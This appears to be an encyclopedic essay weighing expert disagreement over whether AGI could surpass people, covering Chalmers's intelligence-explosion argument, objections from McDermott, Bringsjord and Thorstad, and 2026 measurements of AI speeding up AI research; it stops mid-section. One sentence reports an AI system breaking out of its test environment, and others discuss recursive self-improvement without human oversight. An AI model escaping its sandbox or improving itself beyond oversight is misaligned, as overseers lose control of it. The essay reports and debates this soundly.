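# Expert disagreement over whether artificial general intelligence could surpass human cognition, and how to weigh it

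## The questions in dispute and the people who answer them differently

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers with strong credentials disagree about whether anyone could build such a machine, whether its successors would far outthink people, and whether that would be dangerous. The idea is as old as the field. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) recounts that in 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues proposed to work on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Ten years later the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

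The modern debate began in 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers published an article urging academics to take the prospect seriously. The article drew 26 commentaries. In his 2012 reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected machines to rapidly surpass people, about eleven that leaned that way or at least discussed the idea sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought concern about the dangers of such machines to a much wider public. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016 with a survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) summarises. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, and Etzioni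 responded on 2 November. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described existential risk from AGI as "suddenly, somehow, the topic of the hour".

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable the machine must be. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, quoted alongside others in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Chalmers requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that current language models have general intelligence, since people attribute it to one another on much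 weaker evidence.

A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects to any definition of general intelligence based on tasks. A large enough look-up table, which pairs each possible question with a stored answer, could in principle handle the tasks, yet few people would call it intelligent. Nobody could build a table that large. The objection is also more about whether a machine deserves the word "intelligent" than about what it could do, and its abilities are what matter for most of this dispute.

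Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. For Chalmers, it must be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AGI is a much lower standard. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, warns against taking "AGI" to mean omniscience.

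An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Chalmers and many of the 2012 commentators call it "the singularity", a term Chalmers credits to the novelist Vernor Vinge. Because the idea includes both speed and self-design, it would not cover superintelligence that human engineers reached by ordinary steps over a thousand years.

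An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since nobody can be certain whether one is coming, people in this debate often state a credence, the probability they assign to a claim, from 0 to 1. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put his credence that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 0.5.

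Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe from superintelligence while disagreeing about how likely it is to be built and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one is 90% sure that someone will build it this century and thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do. The other thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone builds it and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. Both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05).

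### Six questions

Etzioni's 2016 article ran under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The survey behind it asked only when superintelligence would arrive, as Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out. That slide from one question to another is common, and there are at least six to keep apart:

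1. Could a machine match human thought in principle?
2. Will anyone build one in practice?
3. When?
4. Would machines then go far beyond us?
5. Would that be dangerous?
6. Does the prospect deserve work now?

An in-principle sceptic answers no to the question of principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, argues that AGI is impossible, however long people work at it, because building it would mean modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. An in-practice sceptic accepts that AGI is possible but expects that nobody will build it, or not for a very long time. Rising test scores count directly against in-practice sceptics who think the work is too hard. They do not refute an argument that mathematics rules AGI out, though they may make a reader suspect a mistake in it.

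Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, was an in-practice sceptic. In a 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she said that there is nothing magical about the mind or brain, that computers could conceivably simulate the principles it works by, and that AI able to equal human intelligence could probably surpass it too. But she thought the project was too difficult and too expensive. She called the Singularity "nonsense" because researchers were nowhere near simulating general human intelligence, which is a judgement about the state of research in 2016 rather than a denial in principle. She later told Jacqui Bealing (2018), in *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, that she would not be surprised if AI never became more intelligent than people across the board, and that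 many AI colleagues thought this view "nuts".

Even people who expect AGI disagree widely about when it will arrive. Chalmers's argument allows centuries for human-level machines to arrive and decades for each further step, so the reply from one of the 2012 commentators that AGI is a long way off does little to weaken it. Chalmers conceded that the gap between the AI of the day and human-level AI might cast doubt on forecasts that it would arrive within years, and perhaps within decades.

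Whether machines would go far beyond us depends partly on the earlier answers, because a superintelligence has general intelligence by definition. Somebody could accept AGI and still deny superintelligence, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that they would have to hold that human intelligence is roughly the limit for machines too, a position that gets harder to defend with each field in which machines surpass people. One doubter was Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale who, by Chalmers's account, saw little reason to think that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible.

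Whether such a machine would be dangerous is a separate question. In 2014 Etzioni rejected the public warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, arguing that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). On this view a very intelligent machine could still have no purposes of its own. Dafoe and Russell write that the risk requires only that people deploy an optimisation process more intelligent than themselves, with badly specified objectives and perhaps no way of taking it back. In their account, the machine need not be malevolent or conscious. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, regards the race between companies to build superintelligence as dangerous and unethical, and thinks a wiser humanity would call a moratorium.

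The remaining question is whether to work on the problem now, and Russell's answers in 2016 show that this is separate from the question of timing. When asked in Etzioni's survey when superintelligence would arrive, Russell chose "more than 25 years", as did most of the other respondents. Etzioni took this as a sign that those respondents saw no threat, since 25 years lay "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But Russell was also urging researchers to start on the problem well in advance. His two views are consistent because a danger can be decades off and take decades to prepare for. Dafoe and Russell noted that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom does not claim in his book that a breakthrough is near.

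The same combination of views is still around. The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably will not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Yet *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a page on the same interview, lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

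McDermott disagreed about priorities and thought that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that the importance of one topic does not make another unimportant. He argued that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within the next century, at least a hundred people should think hard about it, which would still leave millions to work on the environment. This is a good argument against doing no work on the subject, but it doesn't establish whether the right number is a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

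### Nine people

Few of the nine main participants in this dispute have tried to answer all six questions. A year in the second column means the person held the listed post at that date.

| Person | Field and post | Questions chiefly addressed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers | Philosophy; New York University | In principle; far beyond us | Superintelligence will come within centuries unless something such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop prevents it (2010, 2012) |
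| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy; University of Oxford (2016) | Danger; work now | Superintelligence could be disastrous, nobody can date it with precision, and preparation should start early (2014) |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science; University of California, Berkeley (2016) | When; danger; work now | More than 25 years away, and an existential risk that needs work already (2016) |
| Allan Dafoe | Political science; Yale (2016) | Danger; work now | Long-term risk is real whether or not superintelligence is near (2016) |
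| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science; University of Louisville | Danger; work now | The race to superintelligence is dangerous and calls for a moratorium (since the spread of chatbots) |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Computer science and cognitive science; Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | In principle; far beyond us | Ordinary computers cannot reach the human level, and believers in an intelligence explosion lack rational grounds (2012) |
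| Drew McDermott | Computer science; Yale, retired 2018, died 2022 | Far beyond us; work now | Little reason to expect machines far beyond us, and other dangers matter more (2012) |
| Margaret Boden | Cognitive science; University of Sussex, died 2025 | In principle; in practice | Possible in principle, probably never in practice (2016, 2018) |
| Oren Etzioni | Computer science; University of Washington; formerly chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI | Danger; work now | AI systems are tools, and the harms to worry about are nearer ones (2026) |

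Two of the four sceptics have died. McDermott died on 25 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, according to the funeral home's obituary, Beecher and Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott*. Boden died on 18 July 2025, aged 88, according to Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden*. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) credits Boden with a part in discussions of AI's risks and benefits from early on and throughout a long career. This fits the 2016 interview, in which Boden thought that certain dangers already deserved worry but dismissed talk of a robot takeover. Both sceptics' arguments still need answering, but their estimates of how far AI had got describe the machines of 2012 to 2018.

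Bringsjord is harder to place because he makes two claims of different strength. He argues from the theory of computation that AI running on ordinary computers can never reach the level of human minds, which makes him an in-principle sceptic about AI of that kind. He also argues that neither proof nor observation supports the expectation of an intelligence explosion, so people who hold it are fideists, a term from the philosophy of religion for those who believe on faith. He is explicit that this does not show the explosion will not come. The charge is about people's reasons for expecting the explosion, so it would stand even if the explosion came next year. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about believers and still assign the explosion a substantial credence, provided that some weaker kind of reason than proof can support one.

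Bringsjord shows little sign of having changed his position. He gave Mind Matters an interview titled *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), and on his Rensselaer page he announces a forthcoming work on whether AI will match or even exceed human intelligence. As a warm-up for technically inclined readers, he recommends an article on "hypercomputing" minds, meaning minds that can compute what no ordinary computer can.

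Most of what Etzioni has said in recent years concerns harms that do not require superintelligence. Early in 2026, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he rejected the suggestion that AI amounts to a new digital species. He called AI systems "power tools" and said they are unreliable, since an agent can save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He also worried about thousands of AI agents flooding local elections with faked media. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, published in August, Etzioni (2026) agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net.

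In October, Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe. Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, reports that they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's breakout from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error. They agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Strict limits on access make sense both for an unreliable tool and for a machine that might turn on its owners, so two people can support the same rule while holding opposite views of what it guards against. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that either has changed his mind about the danger.

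## Chalmers's argument that machines would surpass us, and McDermott's objections

In his 2010 article, Chalmers split the case for an intelligence explosion into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He writes of human-level AI rather than AGI. "AI+" is his name for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" his name for superintelligence. The argument runs as follows, each step with the proviso "absent defeaters":

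1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these slow time scales to make the premises easier to accept. In 2010, he said he would personally be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

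A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Inability does not count, because then the conclusion would amount to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Since deliberate prevention does count, someone who expects governments to ban the research permanently can accept every premise and still predict that nobody will ever build a superintelligence.

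### From people to AI+

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws, so scientists will in time be able to emulate it. An emulation would simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and Chalmers argues that this would be human-level AI. In his 2012 reply, he gave estimates that he admitted were rough guesses. Emulating individual cells and their connections might take until the end of this century, with another century needed for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence and one more for the body and its surroundings.

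Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Others, including Bringsjord, argue from mathematics that people can do something no ordinary computer can.

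His other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In their 2012 commentary, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected that intelligent life may evolve only by extraordinary luck, on very few planets. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce would still find themselves on one of those planets, so our own existence is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers thought the objection serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation.

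Today's AI systems came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as a possible path, rather than from brain emulation or artificial evolution. This matters because the step from human-level AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But engineers can keep improving a learning algorithm. Anyone who denies that AI+ would follow human-level AI has to hold that people are already at some sort of peak, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to run out at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and either would be an odd coincidence.

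### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is much harder to defend. Chalmers starts from Good's observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at intellectual activities should be able to design a better machine than we can. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than its makers is δ (delta) times as intelligent as they are. If every machine can design a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, the sequence will eventually pass any given level of intelligence. With gains of 10% per generation, for example, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

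That argument depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in a designer's intelligence yields at least a proportionate gain in the intelligence of what it can design. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and only over the generations needed to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers's direct evidence for it is thin. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to produce all sorts of breakthroughs. He also points to Alan Turing, who he says was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

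The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If four successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some scale, the gains grow each time, but on a logarithmic scale they are equal. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

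Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a system that programs well can write one that programs better. Gains in that ability must also improve other abilities, such as scientific reasoning or skill at war. An explosion in programming ability alone would matter much less. He regards how strongly these abilities are linked as an open question.

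Faster computers could add to the effect. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the workers' subjective time. Once machines do the work, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. The laws of physics would stop the doubling, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits.

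### McDermott's objections

In his *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott rejected the step from AI+ to AI++, arguing that gains can continue forever without passing a certain level if each is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Suppose the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is r times the one before. The total stays below 10/(1 − r) points if r is less than 1, but grows without limit if r is 1 or more.

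| r | Total gain after ten generations | Total gain if the series never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | No limit |

So McDermott is right that endless improvement need not lead to superintelligence. But the limit can also lie far above the human level. If people score 100, a series with r = 0.5 ends at 120, while one with r = 0.99 ends at eleven times the human score. The early generations are also a poor guide to the later ones. After ten generations, a series that will stop at 1,000 points looks almost the same as one that will never stop.

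Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, which requires each machine in the sequence to exceed its maker by at least δ, so the gains cannot shrink toward zero. This defends the argument's logic, but Chalmers granted that one could still question whether such machines will keep appearing. In 2010 he had given the example of gains that fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which would compound to only about 21%, and had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

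McDermott also argued that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires only a small extension of one method, to get from human-level AI to AI+, after which he expects the more intelligent systems to come up with new methods. He compares this to leaping from one hill to a higher one instead of climbing the same hill to its top. This answers the objection about the limits of a single method, but whether new methods would keep coming fast enough again depends on the proportionality thesis.

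In a separate note, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), McDermott claimed that Chalmers's extendible methods cannot exist unless P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly as the problem gets bigger. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, it is easy to check whether a proposed route through a thousand cities is shorter than some set distance. Finding such a route can be extremely hard, and the time taken by every known method that is sure to succeed grows extremely fast as cities are added. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

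Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, wrote a rebuttal with his colleague Anna Salamon. They agreed that P and NP probably differ but argued that McDermott had set the standard too high. His definition requires each improved program to efficiently solve every problem up to a certain size in a very hard class. But an intelligence explosion requires only that machines vastly outperform people, who cannot solve those problems efficiently either.

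Muehlhauser says he sent McDermott the rebuttal and McDermott agreed with it. This is one side's account of a private exchange, and the rebuttal did not cover McDermott's other objections. Muehlhauser also reported that the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper after a misunderstanding between McDermott and the editors. The printed paper is therefore an unreliable guide to what McDermott meant. Muehlhauser recommended the corrected version on McDermott's Yale web page.

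Computational difficulty could still slow the process down. If the time needed to solve a routing problem doubles with each extra city, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities. If improving AI is at all like this, each further gain will take far more work than the last. That would not stop machines from passing us, but it would be a reason to expect a low r.

Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. McDermott had allowed that machines might somewhat exceed us, since it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the greatest possible. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if that level were close to the greatest possible. Even if it were, he argues, speed and numbers could make up much of the difference. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds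 of geniuses did in five years. He says such a being might stand to us as we stand to a dog, if not a mouse.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised one of the objections that Chalmers found most interesting. In this parody, a "superteacher" is someone whom we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Nobody expects one, and Chalmers explains that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Machine design may differ on all these points, but somebody has to show that it does. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make an intelligence explosion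 likely.

### How the 26 commentators divided

Chalmers classed about four of the 2012 commentaries as wholeheartedly supportive of the singularity idea, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as outright sceptical. These add up to 25 and leave out the commentary by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was mainly about consciousness. Of the eight AI researchers, three were wholehearted supporters, three were sympathetic, and two, McDermott and Igor Aleksander, rejected the idea. Of the nine philosophers, five were sympathetic and three were sceptical to some degree.

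The balance is different among the dozen or so commentaries that were mainly about whether human-level AI or a singularity will happen. By Chalmers's classification, eight of those came from sceptics and four from supporters or sympathisers. Most of the friendly commentators took the possibility as given and wrote about what would follow from it. Sceptics are more likely to write about whether it will happen, so the eight-to-four split is no better as a poll than the original count. Of the seven outright sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, engaged Chalmers's arguments in detail. Chalmers found it mildly disappointing that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis.

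### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, took up the neglected question in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. Such growth would be extraordinary and should require extraordinary evidence.

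Thorstad also gives specific reasons to doubt it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that machines could not escape this by being better researchers, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

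Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical and financial limits are another obstacle, since chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

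Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

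Bostrom's version of the argument is even more open to objection. In *Superintelligence*, the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving the machine divided by how hard the machine is to improve. Bostrom models a case in which improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, but by 17.9 months the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the formula gives it infinite intelligence at month 18. He cites the history of computer chips in support, assuming that the effort behind each doubling stayed roughly constant, but Thorstad points out that it rose eighteenfold.

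The same figures suggest a reply. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If each doubling of AI's abilities made AI research at least 14% more productive, progress would not slow. Nobody knows whether the figure for chips carries over to AI, and doubling the number of transistors is not the same as doubling intelligence. But even if good ideas get harder to find, growth need not slow if research effort increases fast enough to compensate, and machine researchers might be cheap to copy.

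The bottleneck argument has a similar weakness. A process that runs only ten times faster still completes a century of research in a decade. Chalmers's argument also requires less speed than Bostrom's. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, well within the decades Chalmers allows. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against an explosion within months than against Chalmers's slower version, although diminishing returns could defeat that version too.

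### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to start measuring the feedback directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, a skill they call experimental research taste. The eight tasks were open-ended and of the kind that leading AI companies work on, such as choosing training data. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same separate AI system wrote the code in every run. The models and 24 human experts all had 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard.

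The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. A model that needed 20 hours to match what took an expert 40 would be twice as efficient. Among the leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results, however, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This pattern looks more like the start of Yudkowsky's speed-up than of runaway growth in ability, although faster research can lead to better machines.

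Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figures into an existing forecasting model. Its probability of an explosion driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that the recent trend will continue and that the tasks represent real research at the leading companies. A single benchmark should not change anyone's forecast that much, especially when the trend covers less than a year and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results.

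Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Google DeepMind's October safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The following month, however, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

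Both accounts could be true, since AI may do a large share of the work on each model while computing power and human decisions keep the overall pace unchanged. A company also has some reason to understate a speed-up in a safety report and overstate it in an interview about its products. The report deserves more weight because it was meant to measure the whole process, whereas a string of releases shows only that several models were ready at about the same time.

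The speed-up seems to be larger at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it.

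Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times as much research labour with the same computing power would then yield only about three and a half times the progress. This is a milder form of Thorstad's bottleneck, in which the scarce input slows growth without capping it.

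Machine researchers could speed up progress most directly by improving algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms already cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given level about sixfold each year. But finding out which algorithms work requires running them, so machine researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

So far there is little sign of the shrinking gains that McDermott described. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length. Companies also put far more money and computing power into AI over that period, so faster progress does not show that each gain makes the next one easier. And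 as the arithmetic of r shows, gains can stay substantial for a long time and still approach a limit.

Chalmers thought that a deliberate decision to prevent an intelligence explosion was the most likely thing to stop one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing comparable data, and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In Chalmers's terms, such limits would be a defeater, at least for as long as they held. He doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. Chalmers reports that when he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy,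 they agreed that the US government would probably not try prevention, for fear that another country would get there first.

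## Arguments from logic and mathematics that machines cannot match people

Chalmers treats human-level AI as a matter of engineering and time. Some researchers argue that logic or mathematics rules it out, which would be far more serious than any practical obstacle because no amount of funding could overcome it. Bringsjord makes such an argument, and separately criticizes people's reasons for believing in an intelligence explosion.

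### Bringsjord's charge of faith

In a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that belief in an intelligence explosion needs the same kind of support as belief in a miracle. They class the explosion as an event that is weighty, unseen and remote in time. An event is weighty if rational people who knew it was coming would change their beliefs and behaviour considerably. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet observe, and remote if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Their standard examples are Christian miracles, such as the Resurrection. They do not call the explosion supernatural, and they allow a century for it to happen.

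Such a belief can meet a rationalist or an empiricist standard. The rationalist standard requires a deductive argument in which every step is valid and every premise is at least probable. The empiricist standard requires someone to have perceived the event or the beings directly, perhaps with some deduction added. Anyone whose belief meets neither is a fideist.

The chapter grades the premises on a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The midpoint is for "counterbalanced" claims, on which a rational person would not bet either way. The levels above it are probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. For example, if you are healthy and sober and see a cup in front of you, it is evident that the cup is there. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so if even one premise is counterbalanced, believing the conclusion is wishful thinking.

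Bringsjord and his co-authors then grade Chalmers's premises. It is not certain, they argue, that people will create human-level AI, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds do something no ordinary computer can. Nor is it beyond reasonable doubt, because the people who hold that view of the mind might be right. It is not evident either, because nothing observable in 2012 pointed to it, and a bright toddler was then far better at conversation than any machine. In an earlier abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord even count the toddler's advantage as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

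The co-authors also reject the weaker claim that the premises are merely probable. AI's roots go back to Aristotle's logic, they write, yet after two thousand years machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They also complain that believers never explain what greater-than-human intelligence would consist of. Speed alone would not qualify, they argue, because we would not think aliens our superiors if they played perfect chess only by running a method we already know on faster hardware. Believers would have to name something that the better machine could compute and people could not.

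The charge depends on this last step, because many believers claim only that an explosion is probable. The step was weak in 2012 and is weaker now that people use fluently conversing machines every day, because what people can observe no longer counts against human-level AI as it did. Bringsjord had already conceded in 1992 that a machine would one day pass Turing's test of conversation, though he gave no date.

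Eden and colleagues printed two replies with the chapter. In one, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is "not much use outside of mathematics", and that even careful observation and experiment can rarely settle what engineers will do in future. He recommended drawing up several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He also thought a little faith harmless, since entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less. His example of greater-than-human intelligence was a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's test and is then run much faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". A machine that did a good scientist's yearly work in an afternoon would outperform the scientist for every practical purpose, though Bringsjord could answer that this is only speed again.

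The weakest-link rule is also a poor way to combine uncertain premises. Suppose someone gives each of Chalmers's three premises a credence of 0.7, assuming that the ones before it are true. Under the rule, the conclusion is as strong as any single premise, but the probability that all three are true is only 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The rule is too favorable to believers in that case, but it can also be too harsh. With one premise at 0.5 and two at 0.9, the probability is about 0.4, which is too low for belief but high enough to justify a lot of preparation.

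The demand for proof would also rule out confident disbelief. Nobody can prove that superintelligence will not arrive this century, nobody can perceive the year 2100, and one can suppose without contradiction that the mind is an ordinary computation that engineers will learn to copy. The chapter's class covers only claims that some event will happen or some being exists, so the test does not formally apply to denials. But that follows from how Bringsjord and his co-authors defined the class, and is no reason to hold one side to a higher standard. They themselves wrote that it was "looking highly unlikely" that people would produce human-level AI, then conceded that their case for this "isn't much of an argument".

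A sceptic could answer, as Thorstad does, that anyone who predicts extraordinary change bears the burden of proof. That is a fair reason to start with a low credence, but how low is still a judgement of probability, which neither of Bringsjord's stricter grades of argument can supply.

### Bringsjord's argument from computation

Bringsjord's other claim is about machines themselves. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It moves along an unlimited tape, reading one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes and which way it moves next. Given enough time, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

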